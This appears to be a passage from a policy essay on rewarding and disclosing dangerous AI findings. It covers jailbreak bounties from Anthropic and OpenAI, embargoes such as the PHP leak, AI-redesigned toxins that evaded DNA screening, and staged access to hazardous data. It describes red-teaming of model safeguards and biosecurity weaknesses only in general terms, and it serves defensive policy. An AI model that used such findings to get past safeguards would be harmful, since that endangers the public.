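Anthropic softened the rule after its public test. It had promised $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Different participants won the two prizes. Anthropic then paid a total of $25,000 to the two others who had passed, one of whom had a borderline-universal jailbreak. The extra payments were generous, but finders could not have counted on them.

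With sealed records, a better rule is to rank finders by the date each sealed a working demonstration, and then give them several weeks to write a careful report. The payer could divide a fixed pool among finders who independently sealed the same method before the payer announced it. For example, the first might receive $40,000 and the others split $10,000. Two people who falsely claimed to have found the method independently would gain little, because the pool doesn't grow with the number of finders. Duplicates are also useful to the payer because they show how quickly other people are making the same discovery.

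A developer that says its own staff found the problem first should have to open its own sealed record or pay the finder.

### Paying in parts

A payer can split the reward, giving one part when the evaluator confirms the finding and the rest when the embargo ends. The first part compensates the finder for the work. The finder keeps it even if they leak the details, so the second part has to provide the incentive to stay quiet.

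Suppose that publishing early is worth *g* to the finder, in fame, job offers or money. The final payment is *b*, and the finder loses it if anyone leaks the details before the agreed date. Let *s* be the chance that nobody else leaks. A finder who publishes gains *g* and loses *b*. A finder who stays silent receives *b* with probability *s*, which is worth *s* × *b* on average. Silence therefore pays when

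*s* × *b* ≥ *g*

If *g* is $20,000 and *s* is 0.8, the final payment must be at least $25,000. If the finder can also publish when the embargo ends, and publishing is still worth $8,000 to them as long as nobody has leaked, the payment can fall to $17,000.

Buying silence costs more with each additional reader. In the table, the embargo lasts one year, *g* is $20,000 and each reader has the illustrative 2% annual chance of leaking.

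| Other people who know the details | Chance that none of them leaks | Smallest final payment |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | $22,100 |
| 10 | 82% | $24,500 |
| 20 | 67% | $30,000 |
| 50 | 36% | $54,900 |

This rule is unfair to finders. With *s* at 0.8, a finder who keeps every promise still loses the money one time in five because of someone else's mistake. A finder can also lose it when an independent rediscovery is mistaken for a leak. The payer saves $25,000 if one of its own employees leaks the details, which weakens its incentive to guard them. At the least, the payer should hand the money to an independent party at the start and never get it back after a leak.

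A fairer rule takes the payment away only if the payer can show that the finder was responsible. If *q* is the chance of showing this when it is true, and an innocent finder never loses the money, a finder does at least as well financially by staying silent when *q* × *b* is at least *g*. With *q* at 0.5, the final payment must be $40,000, and every honest finder receives it. Under the harsher rule, the average honest finder receives 0.8 × $25,000, or $20,000, so the fairer rule would cost this payer twice as much.

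The difference is often smaller in practice. A finder who publishes to win credit has to sign the work, so *q* is close to 1 and a payment slightly above $20,000 is enough. Neither rule does much to deter a secret sale to an attacker, because the payer may never learn of it and even the harsher rule depends on somebody noticing the leak. A payer should therefore use the fairer rule and treat the final payment as protection against early publication but not against secret sales.

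The final payment also needs a set date. If the finder had to wait until the developer fixed the problem, a slow developer could delay the payment indefinitely.

### Swapping a secret for money without a middleman

The finder and the payer still have to decide who moves first. If they only exchange messages, whoever has the last message to send can keep it back after receiving everything else. Zero-knowledge contingent payment uses the Bitcoin network to prevent this. In Bitcoin Core's *Zero knowledge contingent payments announcement* (2016), the programmer Gregory Maxwell describes the steps:

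1. The buyer writes a program that can recognise the information it wants.
2. The seller encrypts the information and sends the buyer the encrypted file and a hash of the decryption key. A zero-knowledge proof shows that the file would satisfy the buyer's program and that the hash matches the key.
3. The buyer checks the proof and locks a payment on the Bitcoin network. The seller can collect it only by revealing the key.
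4. The seller collects the money, and the buyer decrypts the file. If the seller does nothing for about a day, the buyer can take the money back.

Maxwell used the method to buy the solution to a 16-by-16 Sudoku puzzle for 0.10 bitcoin. The proof took about 20 seconds on a laptop.

The demonstration's proof system needed secret starting values, and Maxwell had let the buyer choose them to stop the seller from forging proofs. But researchers showed that a dishonest buyer could choose values that made the proof reveal part of the solution, as Princeton CITP's *Breaking, fixing, and extending zero-knowledge contingent payments* (2017) explains. They used this attack to get part of a Sudoku solution from the original seller's software without paying, and they described ways to repair the method.

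Even a repaired version suits few dangerous findings, because the buyer has to be able to write the checking program. That rules out most jailbreaks and all laboratory results. For information that only people can judge, Maxwell mentions that the buyer could inspect a random sample instead, but a sample of a hazardous file may itself be hazardous.

CoinGeek points out that the buyer can also decline to pay after seeing the proof. Someone buying a Sudoku solution would then have learned only that a solution exists. But a government that only wants to know whether a model has a certain ability would have no reason left to pay, because it would have learned the answer from the proof, even though the contract kept the method hidden.

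A successful sale creates another danger because the seller reveals the key on a public blockchain, so anyone who later steals the encrypted file can open it. The scheme also works equally well for attackers and legitimate payers, because the network does not check who is buying.

An escrow agent avoids most of these problems. The payer deposits the money before the evaluation starts, and the agent releases it if the evaluator confirms the claim. The payer can't refuse to pay after learning the verdict, and doesn't need to see the method. Both sides have to trust the agent with the money, but they already trust the evaluator with the method, which is more dangerous.

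### How governments paid for secret inventions

The British government paid Frank Whittle, a Royal Air Force officer, for the jet engine he had developed. The work was so sensitive that Whittle visited Washington in July 1942 under an assumed name, according to AIAA's *Medalist for 1946* (2024). After the war, the Royal Commission on Awards to Inventors recommended paying him £100,000 tax-free, according to Kings Norton's *A Wrack Behind*. Whittle received it shortly after leaving the air force in 1948, according to the Centre for Scientific Archives' *Sir Frank Whittle*.

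Whittle had not asked for the money. *Jet Inventor*, a May 1948 newspaper report, says he thought it wrong to claim for inventions developed while serving. By then the government had paid him £10,000 on account, and the newspaper expected an award of up to £50,000. The commission could wait because the engine was in use and anyone could see its value. The value of a dangerous AI finding is harder to judge afterwards because it lies in harm that did not happen.

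The United States set up a standing procedure for atomic inventions in 1946. Inventors had to report them to the Atomic Energy Commission, which could grant awards and took advice from a Patent Compensation Board. Under Title 42 of the U.S. Code, the government can also reward an especially meritorious contribution to atomic energy, with the President's approval. The Board's rules in the eCFR, the online federal regulations, cover compensation for inventions the government has ordered kept secret.

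In 1948 a couple applied for royalties, compensation and an award, based partly on a 1929 communications patent, according to *Fletcher v. United States Atomic Energy Commission*. In *Cornell Joel Grossman, D.D.S. v. United States of America* (1957), a dentist asked to be recognized as the first person to give the government the formulas for the hydrogen bomb. The Board held a hearing on that claim after a court sent the case back.

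A public offer to pay for secret knowledge will attract people who claim to have it, and the payer has to consider their claims without showing them anything secret. Under the American system, inventors who thought their compensation too low could sue in the Court of Claims or a federal district court. AI bounties have no equivalent, and OpenAI and Anthropic have the final say on whether a jailbreak counts as universal.

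### Do bounties create hazards?

A bounty pays people to produce the harmful outputs it is meant to guard against. Rethink Priorities compares producing the most harmful of these to gain-of-function research on pathogens. It expects the risk to grow as models become more capable, and recommends that organisers review every year whether public testing is still safe.

The risk a reward creates depends on what it pays for. A tester who gets a model to answer OpenAI's fixed questions has created a method for getting those answers, but OpenAI can respond to it. Anthropic has tested safeguards before releasing them, which lets it fix a weakness before the public encounters it. An open prize for the most alarming biological discovery would be much worse, because contestants would compete to produce the most dangerous result. A payer should therefore reward the smallest demonstration that establishes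 the claim, and pay in full when a finder stops early because the next step looks too dangerous.

Payers can also reward people for reporting hazards that are already public. Since May 2025 Anthropic has accepted reports of universal jailbreaks that people find on social media and other public platforms, but it did not promise money for them. Paying for these reports would not lead to new jailbreaks as long as people could not post a jailbreak themselves and then collect a reward for reporting it.

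### What non-disclosure agreements hide

A developer that pays people to keep their findings private can also use that secrecy to hide its own failures. Rethink Priorities warned in 2023 that a bounty program with private submissions would pay people not to publish striking examples of AI danger that they might have found anyway. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* notes that OpenAI's public safety bounty had rewarded only six vulnerabilities, and that OpenAI does not explain which reports it accepts or rejects. The post suggests that OpenAI's systems are probably mostly robust already, but that the company could also be defining its terms narrowly to save money, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right.

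Some secrecy is unavoidable because a working jailbreak is hazardous, but the totals from testing are much less so, and Anthropic has published them. For its public test, it reported how many people joined, how long they worked and how many passed each question, and it named the winners. For a later version of its safeguards, Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports 1,700 hours of testing and 198,000 attempts, which uncovered one high-risk vulnerability and no universal jailbreak.

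A non-disclosure agreement for a dangerous finding should cover the method but not silence the finder completely. The finder needs the right to take the report to a named outside evaluator if the developer rejects or ignores it. The agreement should also let the finder speak to regulators and a lawyer, and require the developer to publish yearly totals of reports, rewards and rejections.

### Legal protection for finders

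Someone who tests a model for dangerous abilities may break the developer's terms of use, and possibly computer misuse laws. New American AI laws do little to help. Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten bills in seven states. Four of the bills had become law by August 2026. The ten bills regulate large developers and create no new offences for researchers, but none contains a safe harbour, a rule that protects people who do authorised research in good faith.

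Disclose.io expects that a legal duty to reduce the risk of cyberattacks will indirectly give developers one more reason to refuse any request that resembles an attack, even from an authorised tester. Connecticut's law is the best of the group because it defines a cyberattack as access that is unauthorised or exceeds authorisation, which excludes authorised tests. However, the law still doesn't forbid a developer from treating such a test as misuse.

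For now, a finder's protection comes mainly from the payer's written terms. These should name the models the finder may test and the methods they may use, and promise that the developer will not sue the finder or close their account for work within those limits. The terms should also cover honest mistakes that the finder reports promptly. People who discover something by accident have no such agreement, so a programme should extend the same promise to them if they stop and report at once.

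A developer's promise cannot bind prosecutors or give permission to attack somebody else's computers. OpenAI, for instance, tells participants in its safety bounty that some tests must comply with third parties' terms. A company also cannot waive secrecy or export laws, so a payer that invites findings about weapons should provide finders with independent legal advice before they submit anything.

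### What a price list and a payment reveal

A list of rewards shows what the payer fears and which weaknesses it doubts its own staff will find. When OpenAI doubled its biology reward, it told both attackers and testers that someone would pay at least $50,000 for a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6. Bonuses for testing new features also show where a company expects flaws.

Fixed prices make it easier to infer what a researcher found from the amount they were paid. If a researcher in GitHub's public programme mentions receiving $10,000, others can infer that the flaw was critical. Under GitHub's old ranges, the same payment could have meant either a high-severity or a critical flaw. A $50,000 payment from OpenAI's biology bounty would reveal even more, because it would identify the company, the field, the kind of finding and probably the model.

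Averages can also reveal individual payments. *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs* found that OpenAI's safety bounty listed an average payment over three months of $250, the minimum it paid. Every payment in that period must have been $250, so anyone could infer that OpenAI had rewarded nothing serious.

A payer can hide more by using an intermediary that handles many kinds of reward, sending the money on the same day each month, and publishing only yearly totals. A contingent payment hides less because its date and amount stay on a public blockchain, although outsiders can't see what the buyer bought. Naming winners gives them credit but also lets criminals know who has a working method, so each finder should choose whether and when to be named.

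## Releasing the details in stages and to vetted readers

After the payer rewards the finder, somebody has to decide what happens to the hazardous details. Defenders may need them, and other researchers may want to check them. A programme can wait until the details are less dangerous and then release them to everyone. It can also give them to a few vetted readers while they are still dangerous. Software companies mostly delay release, and some biologists have begun to vet readers.

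### Release by date

Normally, someone who finds a software flaw tells the maker privately. The maker writes a fix and releases it with a short public notice, and the finder publishes the full details after users have had time to install the fix. Deadlines keep the process moving, because without one a maker could ask the finder to stay quiet for years.

Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used products, gives makers 90 days to release a fix. Under its *90+30 policy*, the team publishes the details 30 days after the fix if the maker meets the deadline, and on day 90 if it does not. A maker that needs more time can ask for a grace period of up to 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw against users, the deadline is seven days and the grace period is three.

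| Example | Day when the details come out |
|---|---|
| Fix on day 47 | 77 |
| Fix on day 83 | 113 |
| Fix on day 100, in a grace period | 120 |
| No fix or grace period | 90 |
| Flaw under attack, fix on day 5 | 35 |
| Flaw under attack, fix on day 9, in a grace period | 37 |
| Flaw under attack, no fix or grace period | 7 |

A maker that uses the whole grace period and releases its fix on day 104 leaves users only 16 days to install it. The team and the maker can agree to publish earlier, but the policy has no exception for a flaw that nobody can fix.

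The fix also reveals the flaw, because an attacker can compare the old and new versions of the software to see what changed. Withholding the details for 30 days after a fix therefore protects users only from attackers who can't make this comparison, and AI models have made it easier. Hosted AI models have an advantage because a new safeguard runs on the developer's own servers, where attackers can test it but can't inspect it directly.

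### Google's early notices

In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it announces a flaw long before publishing the details. Willis (2025), writing for the team, explains that many flaws lie in components such as chips and their drivers. A component's maker may have a fix ready before the companies that use the component have added the fix to their products. To alert those companies, Google publishes a notice within about a week of reporting a flaw. The notice names the maker and the product and gives the report date and the 90-day deadline. Google applies the same rule to flaws found by Big Sleep, a joint project of Project Zero and Google DeepMind.

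Willis expected the notices to draw more attention to unfixed flaws but said they would not help attackers, because Google withholds all technical details until the deadline. A notice reveals more when the product is small. The first list, in Google Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* (2025), included two flaws in Windows and one in the Dolby Unified Decoder. The Windows entries give an attacker little help because Windows is so large. But the decoder is a single component, so attackers who read its entry learned that a skilled team had found a flaw in a fairly small body of code and that the maker had until 25 September to fix it.

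### The PHP leak

In October 2026 a similar hint caused trouble. About 70% of websites whose server software is known use the programming language PHP. According to the PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026), a PHP developer noticed the first signs of a memory fault in 2024, but nobody knew how to exploit it and the security team could not agree on a fix. On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way to take over servers through the fault. OpenAI independently reported the same root cause that day, and on 24 August the security firm Wiz reported further ways to attack it.

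The maintainers worked on a fix in secret and sent it to other companies in advance so that everyone could update at once. Krazit (2026) reports in *How the security community found the PHP flaws* that the participants wanted secrecy because current AI models can quickly turn a known flaw into a working attack. By the end, close to 100 vendors were taking part in the embargo.

*Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* (Barnes, 2026) gives the account of Dan Lorenc, chief executive of Chainguard, a company that distributes secure versions of open-source software. Lorenc says that one of the original researchers told Chainguard on Friday 16 October that something was coming in PHP, and that Chainguard found the same flaw that night using its own tools and a leading AI model with a basic prompt. He was defending a decision to break the embargo, so he had a reason to stress how easy the flaw was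 to find, and Chainguard might have found it without the hint. But the hint apparently contained little more than the product's name, which Google's notices also give. Willis's assurance that such notices do not help attackers is less convincing now than in 2025.

More serious leaks followed. On 20 October a Hacker News user posted the official identifiers of two PHP flaws. The post claimed both had the maximum severity of 10, affected versions as old as PHP 5 and let attackers take over servers, according to Poireault (2026), in *Critical PHP Vulnerabilities Leaked Ahead of Scheduled Security Patch*. The PHP team had rated them 9.2. The user later apologised and said they had not known about any embargo, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Calif also published a video of its attack by mistake. It deleted the video,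 but copies spread and, according to the PHP Foundation, sped up other people's work on an exploit, as Greig (2026) reports in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

The maintainers brought the release forward by a day, to 14:00 UTC on 21 October. Chainguard published software containing the fix at 07:41 that morning. That gave attackers more than six hours to study the fix while most users waited for it.

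### Who may end an embargo early

Lorenc says that several security vendors had confirmed attacks in the wild, and that the embargo's guidelines allowed an early release in that case. Nils Adermann, a board member of the PHP Foundation, replied that the vendors had seen only people probing the flaws and trying to exploit them, and had not confirmed that anyone succeeded. Barnes sides with the foundation because attackers are always probing something, so no embargo would last if probing were enough to end it.

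Barnes is probably right about the six hours, which helped Chainguard's users but left everyone else worse off. But the dispute was possible because the participants disagreed about what counted as exploitation and who could act on it. If each of 100 vendors has a 1% chance of wrongly deciding to release early, the chance that at least one does is 63%. A programme should therefore name one person who can end an embargo, with a deputy for nights and weekends. It should also define the evidence that person needs, such as a successful attack on a real system or a working method posted in public.

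### What the PHP leak caused

Companies and governments took hundreds of websites offline on 21 October. The BBC and the Wikimedia Foundation were among those that temporarily limited access to their sites, according to *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026). *PHP2Shell* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that these closures were precautions and do not show that anyone had hacked the sites. The European Union's computer emergency team had advised organisations that could not patch immediately to consider disconnecting exposed applications from public networks.

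The evidence about actual attacks changed over the following week. Arghire (2026), in *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches*, dated the earliest known attempt to 17 October and reported that mass activity began shortly after the fixes came out. By 26 October attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass break-ins (SC Media UK, *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*). Two days later, Corvin (2026), in *PHP2Shell breach hits US government-linked network*, reported that China-linked hackers had compromised 24 firewalls and breached a network connected to the US government.

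The attempt on 17 October came three days before the forum post, so the post cannot have caused it. *PHP had a rough week for security, but the pain isn't over yet* (Whittaker, 2026) suggests that skilled attackers had either stolen the details or found the flaws themselves. Whittaker still concludes that the embargo largely worked, since the biggest web hosts had the fix in time, but adds that the defenders were lucky that the flaws were hard to exploit.

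Many servers will stay exposed because the fixes cover only PHP 8.2 and later. The security group Cisco Talos estimated that roughly half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a fix. On Anthropic's dashboard, only about one in eight reported flaws had a known patch, which also suggests that the date for making a flaw public often arrives before users are safe.

### Ten months of confidential repair

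In October 2023 researchers led by Microsoft found a weakness in the software that DNA manufacturers use to catch orders for dangerous sequences. Eric Horvitz and Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft, with David Baker of the University of Washington, had AI tools redesign the toxin ricin and submitted the results to four manufacturers. Nearly all the redesigned versions passed the screening, according to The Tech's *Preventing the next bioweapon*. The team had prepared the study for a workshop on AI safety, where the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council held up the paper and told them that they probably did not want to distribute it.

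The team treated the weakness as a software flaw. It privately told DNA companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers, and worked with them for ten months to test and repair the screening software. It published the study in *Science* only in October 2025, after companies had widely adopted the repairs, according to Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology*. The repaired software caught almost all the sequences the team considered hazardous. Nobody made the redesigned proteins in a laboratory, so nobody knows how many would have been toxic. Skipping that step made the study less conclusive, but it also meant that the team never produced a new poison.

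Microsoft's *Paraphrase Project* lists 12 contributors from eight organisations, including the makers of screening software and the DNA companies that used it. Officials and workshop guests also knew about the weakness, but the group was probably far smaller than in the PHP case. The contributors also had less reason to race each other, since a company gained little from being first to announce a weakness in its own defences.

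### How the Paraphrase Project shares its details

Even after the repairs, the full study was unsafe to publish because its methods could help someone look for the next weakness. For several weeks the team discussed the problem with government agencies and biosecurity experts. Some wanted full openness so that other researchers could repeat and extend the work, while others wanted to withhold more. *Science* rejected the team's first submission because it withheld too much detail for anyone to reproduce the study.

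The solution was to publish the paper and place the hazardous data and code with the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit organisation. The arrangement has six main parts:

- **Tiers:** IBBIS holds the material in several levels, from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software.
- **Review:** a researcher gives their identity, affiliation and intended use, and a committee of biosecurity experts decides whether the request is legitimate.
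- **Agreements:** an approved reader signs terms tailored to the request, including a promise not to disclose the material.
- **Declassification:** IBBIS can open material when the risk subsides.
- **Succession:** a trusted organisation takes over if IBBIS can no longer do the job.
- **Endowment:** the team gave IBBIS money to run the system permanently, following the model of a century-long study of AI at Stanford University.

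Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading scientific journal formally endorsed tiered access for an information hazard. The arrangement also provided the restricted channel that the US advisory board lacked in the H5N1 dispute. The endowment and succession plan matter because the details may stay hazardous for decades, after a project's staff have moved on and its grants have ended.

Microsoft's account dates from when the system opened. It includes no figures for requests, approvals or refusals, and no mention of an outside group trying to repeat the study. The editors of *Science* accepted the arrangement, but there is no public evidence yet that it lets a qualified stranger reproduce the results in a reasonable time. IBBIS could fill much of this gap by publishing yearly totals and the median time to a decision, which would reveal little about the material.

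The declassification rule also needs a firmer test than "when risks subside". Otherwise, the tiers could stay closed longer than necessary, as the Royal Society's wartime papers did. Reviewing each tier every two years, and requiring a written reason to keep it closed, would make this less likely.

Each approved reader adds to the risk of a leak, because even someone who has signed an agreement can carelessly lose a file. Tiers of access reduce this risk if most readers need only the lower tiers. Letting readers use the material without giving them a copy also reduces it.

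### Managed access to biological AI tools

*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) applies this idea to AI models that predict or design biological molecules. The framework, published in January by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security nonprofit, gives each tool a risk level and sets different conditions for downloading the model and for using it through a hosted service. It complements the proposed Biosecurity Data Levels, which cover the data used to train such models.

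| Risk level | Who may download the full model | Who may use the hosted service |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool | Identifiable, legitimate users |
| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires the tool | Legitimate users with a reason to use the tool |

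The level depends mainly on how far someone could misuse the tool. It rises if the developer trained the model on new experimental data, if the model can produce designs unlike anything in nature, or if it works across many organisms. For example, a general model trained on a wide range of protein sequences might be at level 2 if nobody has tested its designs in a laboratory. A model trained on the genomes of high-risk pathogens, with new experiments to confirm its predictions, would be at level 4.

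The checks on users also get stricter at higher levels. For a download at level 2, the host confirms the user's email address or telephone number and looks for a connection to a suitable institution. At level 3, it might hold a video call or check an identity document, and confirm that the user belongs to the scientific community. At level 4, it also examines the project, for example by requesting grant documents or contacting a colleague who knows the plans.

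A hosted service can have looser access rules than a downloadable model because the host can watch for unusual numbers of queries, block dangerous requests and close accounts. A user who has downloaded everything can remove the safeguards and pass the model on. Withholding only the weights may not prevent this, since someone with the code, the training data and enough computing power could train an equivalent model.

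Carter and Butchello based the framework on interviews, case studies and a workshop, so it reflects informed judgment but hasn't been tested. Their interviewees worried that legitimacy checks favour well-known institutions over new ones and over researchers in poorer countries. One interviewee wanted a person to review the information, because automatic checks could miss legitimate users in unusual circumstances. A reward programme has the same problem, since many of its finders, and some of the people able to check their work, will have no institutional affiliation.

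The programme could also offer access to a finder's method through a hosted service. Suppose a finder has an elicitation method that makes a model much better at finding software flaws. An evaluator could install the method on a protected server and let approved defenders submit their own code for examination without seeing the prompts. The host would have to check that each user owned or maintained the code, because an attacker could exploit the flaws the service found. The arrangement would not suit a method for producing weapons, since the answers themselves would be hazardous no matter who received them.

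### When an ability has no patch

Releasing details by date is based on the assumption that a fix will eventually make publication safer. Toby Shevlane and Allan Dafoe questioned this assumption in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (2020). They argued that publishing a discovery can help both attackers and defenders, and that the balance depends on what each side would have learned anyway, how well each can use the knowledge, and whether defenders have a good countermeasure. Software makers often have one, because they can write a patch once and copy it to millions of machines. But many misuses of AI exploit people and institutions, which are harder to fix. If a model can write convincing lies, no patch can make the public immune to them. Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that AI researchers should not assume disclosure helps defenders as often as it does in software, though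 they did not conclude that researchers should always keep secrets.

Later events support their caution about AI. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers the weights of its LLaMA language model, and within about a week somebody had posted them on a public forum. Meta could not get them back. Carter and Butchello likewise note that once a developer releases every component of a biological model, some version will probably always be available. In *Structured Access* (2022), Shevlane proposed that developers let people use powerful models through controlled interfaces instead of handing over copies. The NTI framework now recommends this approach for riskier biological tools.

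AI has also weakened the contrast with software, because it helps attackers find and exploit flaws before many users have installed a patch. PHP had a fix that anyone on a supported version could install, but publication still left many older servers exposed.

The Paraphrase Project, on the other hand, found a defence without changing the dangerous ability. The AI tools could still redesign toxins, but the project repaired the screening software that DNA suppliers use to check orders. So a finder who hears that a model cannot be patched should ask what an attacker would have to do next, and whether someone could block that step. Blocking a later step works best when attackers depend on a few suppliers. It is harder for cyberattacks, because the attacker may need only a computer and there are millions of potential targets.

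### Three triggers for ending an embargo

A fixed deadline works badly for an ability with no patch. The public suffers for the developer's slowness if the finder publishes the method on day 90 whether or not it has been fixed, but the embargo may never end if the finder promises to wait for a complete fix. A programme can instead release details in response to specific events, and only as much as each event justifies.

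| Trigger | How to test it | What the programme could release |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are in place | An outside evaluator tries the method and close variations on every affected model, and they fail | A general description, then the method if no vulnerable copies remain in public hands |
| Defenders are ready | A stated share of them passes a test against the threat | Technical details to the remaining defenders, then to other researchers |
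| A public model has the same ability | Ordinary users get the same result without the finder's method | A public warning and the test scores |

The safeguards trigger should not depend on the developer's word. It should also require safeguards on other companies' models, which Anthropic's new classifier could not protect after the Fable 5 report. If the method works on a model that people have downloaded, only vetted readers should get the details, even if every hosted service is safe.

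If the programme releases details once enough defenders are ready, it has to decide in advance what share is enough. It might wait until companies handling 90% of DNA orders can catch a new kind of sequence. Choosing that figure means judging how much risk the remaining 10% poses, since an attacker will look for companies that have not updated. Defenders need the hazardous details to prepare for some threats, so a few must receive them well before the threshold is reached.

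Secrecy is less useful once a public model has the same ability, but some details can still be dangerous. Suppose a finder uses a complicated elicitation method on a closed model, and an open-weight model, which anyone can download, later becomes equally capable in principle. The same method might bring out the ability in the open model, and nobody can repair the copies of that model, so publishing the method then could do more harm than before. The programme should treat the public model as a reason to release the method only if ordinary prompts already work as well as the method does. But a warning becomes urgent as soon as a widely available model has the ability.

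### How long a lead lasts

The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about a year. In October 2025 it used a broader measure and put the average gap at about three months. Both estimates predate the models of 2026, and an average over many benchmarks may not match the gap for one dangerous task. That gap may be wider if a developer removed the relevant material from an open model's training data, or narrower if an open model is unusually strong in that field. The estimates are useful for planning, but an evaluator should rerun the finder's test on each major open model to see whether the trigger has been met.

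If open models lag closed ones by three months and the finder discovers the ability one month after the closed model's release, defenders have about two months before anyone can download a model with the same ability. A 90-day embargo would still be in force for about a month after that. If defenders need six months to prepare, the open model will arrive about four months before they are ready. The programme therefore has to tell the key defenders as soon as an evaluator confirms the finding and help them protect the most important targets first, because keeping the secret better would not delay the open model.

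Scheduled reviews are still useful when no trigger for release has occurred. On day 90, for example, an outside evaluator could examine the developer's progress and publish the finding's severity without the method. This would give the developer a reason to act without exposing the public to the risk of full disclosure. The evaluator could repeat this every 90 days, explaining in writing each time the method was withheld.

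Some methods may never become safe to release. After several reviews with no legitimate requests, the holders might decide that deleting the last copies is safer than guarding them. They should ask the finder first, because after deletion the finder could no longer open the sealed record and prove its contents. The evaluator should keep a signed verdict with the public hash and the date of the check, so that the finder can still claim credit once the copies are deleted.

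## What outsiders can infer when the details stay secret

Outsiders can learn a lot about a dangerous method without seeing it. They can work out that it exists, and they can use every reassurance about what it doesn't affect to rule out places to look. Each fact may seem harmless on its own, but an attacker can combine them.

### What it is worth to know that a finding exists

A search makes financial sense for an attacker when

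*p* × *V* > *C*

where *p* is the attacker's chance of success, *V* is the value of the prize and *C* is the cost of the search. Suppose the prize is worth $10 million. An attacker with a 5% chance of success can justify spending up to $500,000. If a credible announcement raises that chance to 90%, the limit rises to $9 million, even though the announcement contains no technical detail.

Most announcements would have a smaller effect. An attacker's chance of success is the chance that a method exists multiplied by the chance of finding it if it does. An announcement settles only whether the method exists. If an attacker had put those chances at 10% and 50%, the announcement would raise the chance of success from 5% to 50%, and the limit would rise to $5 million. An unskilled attacker would gain less. The prize also shrinks as defenders respond. If they protect half the targets before the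 attacker finishes, the $9 million limit falls to $4.5 million.

The formula leaves out rivals, who may claim the prize first, and thieves, who would rather steal the method than rediscover it. It is also based on an attacker who seeks profit, but a government that wants to read another country's messages may spend far more than any criminal could earn from them.

### What it is worth to know where not to look

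Suppose an attacker has 64 equally likely places to look, and a statement rules out all but eight. The information gained, in bits, is the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of candidates before the statement to candidates after it, so the attacker gains log₂(64/8) = 3 bits. Another statement that halves the remaining list adds one more bit, and one that only repeats an earlier exclusion adds none.

Real candidates are rarely equally likely. If the attacker already thought there was a 90% chance that the answer was among those eight, the statement reveals only about 0.15 bits. Bits also don't measure danger, because one remaining candidate may take a day to check while another takes ten years.

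The effect on costs is easier to interpret. Suppose that checking a candidate costs $200,000 and always reveals a weakness if there is one. In the table, 5% and 90% are the chances that exactly one of the candidates has a weakness worth $10 million to the attacker.

| What the attacker knows | Expected prize | Expected cost of the search | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither fact (5%, 64 candidates) | $0.5 million | $12.5 million | None |
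| Where to look (5%, 8 candidates) | $0.5 million | $1.6 million | None |
| That a weakness exists (90%, 64 candidates) | $9 million | $7.1 million | $1.9 million |
| Both facts (90%, 8 candidates) | $9 million | $1.0 million | $8.0 million |

In this example, the short list is useless to an attacker who doubts that any weakness exists, but it more than quadruples the profit of an attacker who knows there is a weakness. Anyone approving a public statement should therefore consider it alongside everything already public, including statements by other organisations.

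### The cryptography announcements of December 2026

Rumours spread before any announcement, and Zvi (2026), in *AI Makes Breakthroughs in Cryptography*, traces much of this early talk to a misreading of Scott Aaronson, who had written that AI labs were almost certainly "sitting on one or more bombshells". Anthropic published its lattice papers on 30 November, and many people then confused them with the secret findings.

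On 2 December the White House's cyber office, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency said in a joint statement on the NSA's website that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting the security of some cryptography in use. They added that the discoveries did not present "an immediate and widespread threat" to it. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) reports that the NSA separately told operators of the most sensitive government networks to "immediately accelerate" their move to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand quantum computers. The agencies named no companies or algorithms, but the plural "companies" showed that there was more than one source.

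Eight technology companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, backed the NSA's advice that evening. By then, Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, had linked the warning to the two-day-old lattice papers, which were the obvious explanation.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre ruled out that explanation on 3 December. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists that the discovery was new and valid and concerned other algorithms, which were already in use (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). He would not identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers. The prime minister's office agreed with the NSA that the discoveries could pose a serious risk but said the danger was not imminent (The News International, 2026, *Britain says AI advances pose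 encryption threat*).

The same day, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had made the discoveries, and both companies confirmed this on 5 December (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'*). Late on 3 December, NIST, the US standards agency, said it remained confident in its post-quantum standards. But Soghoian (2026) points out in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* that this assurance seems to concern Anthropic's published research, not the secret findings.

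Anthropic and OpenAI said in their own statement that the weaknesses did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. They also said the weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, which rules out a programming mistake in a particular product.

Outsiders can't tell how many bits of information these exclusions revealed, because that depends on what each attacker already suspected. The exclusion of the post-quantum standards was the most informative, but it was also the most useful to defenders. People who have to leave a weakened system need to know which systems are safe to move to, so the labs could hardly have left it out.

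### Did the official warnings conflict?

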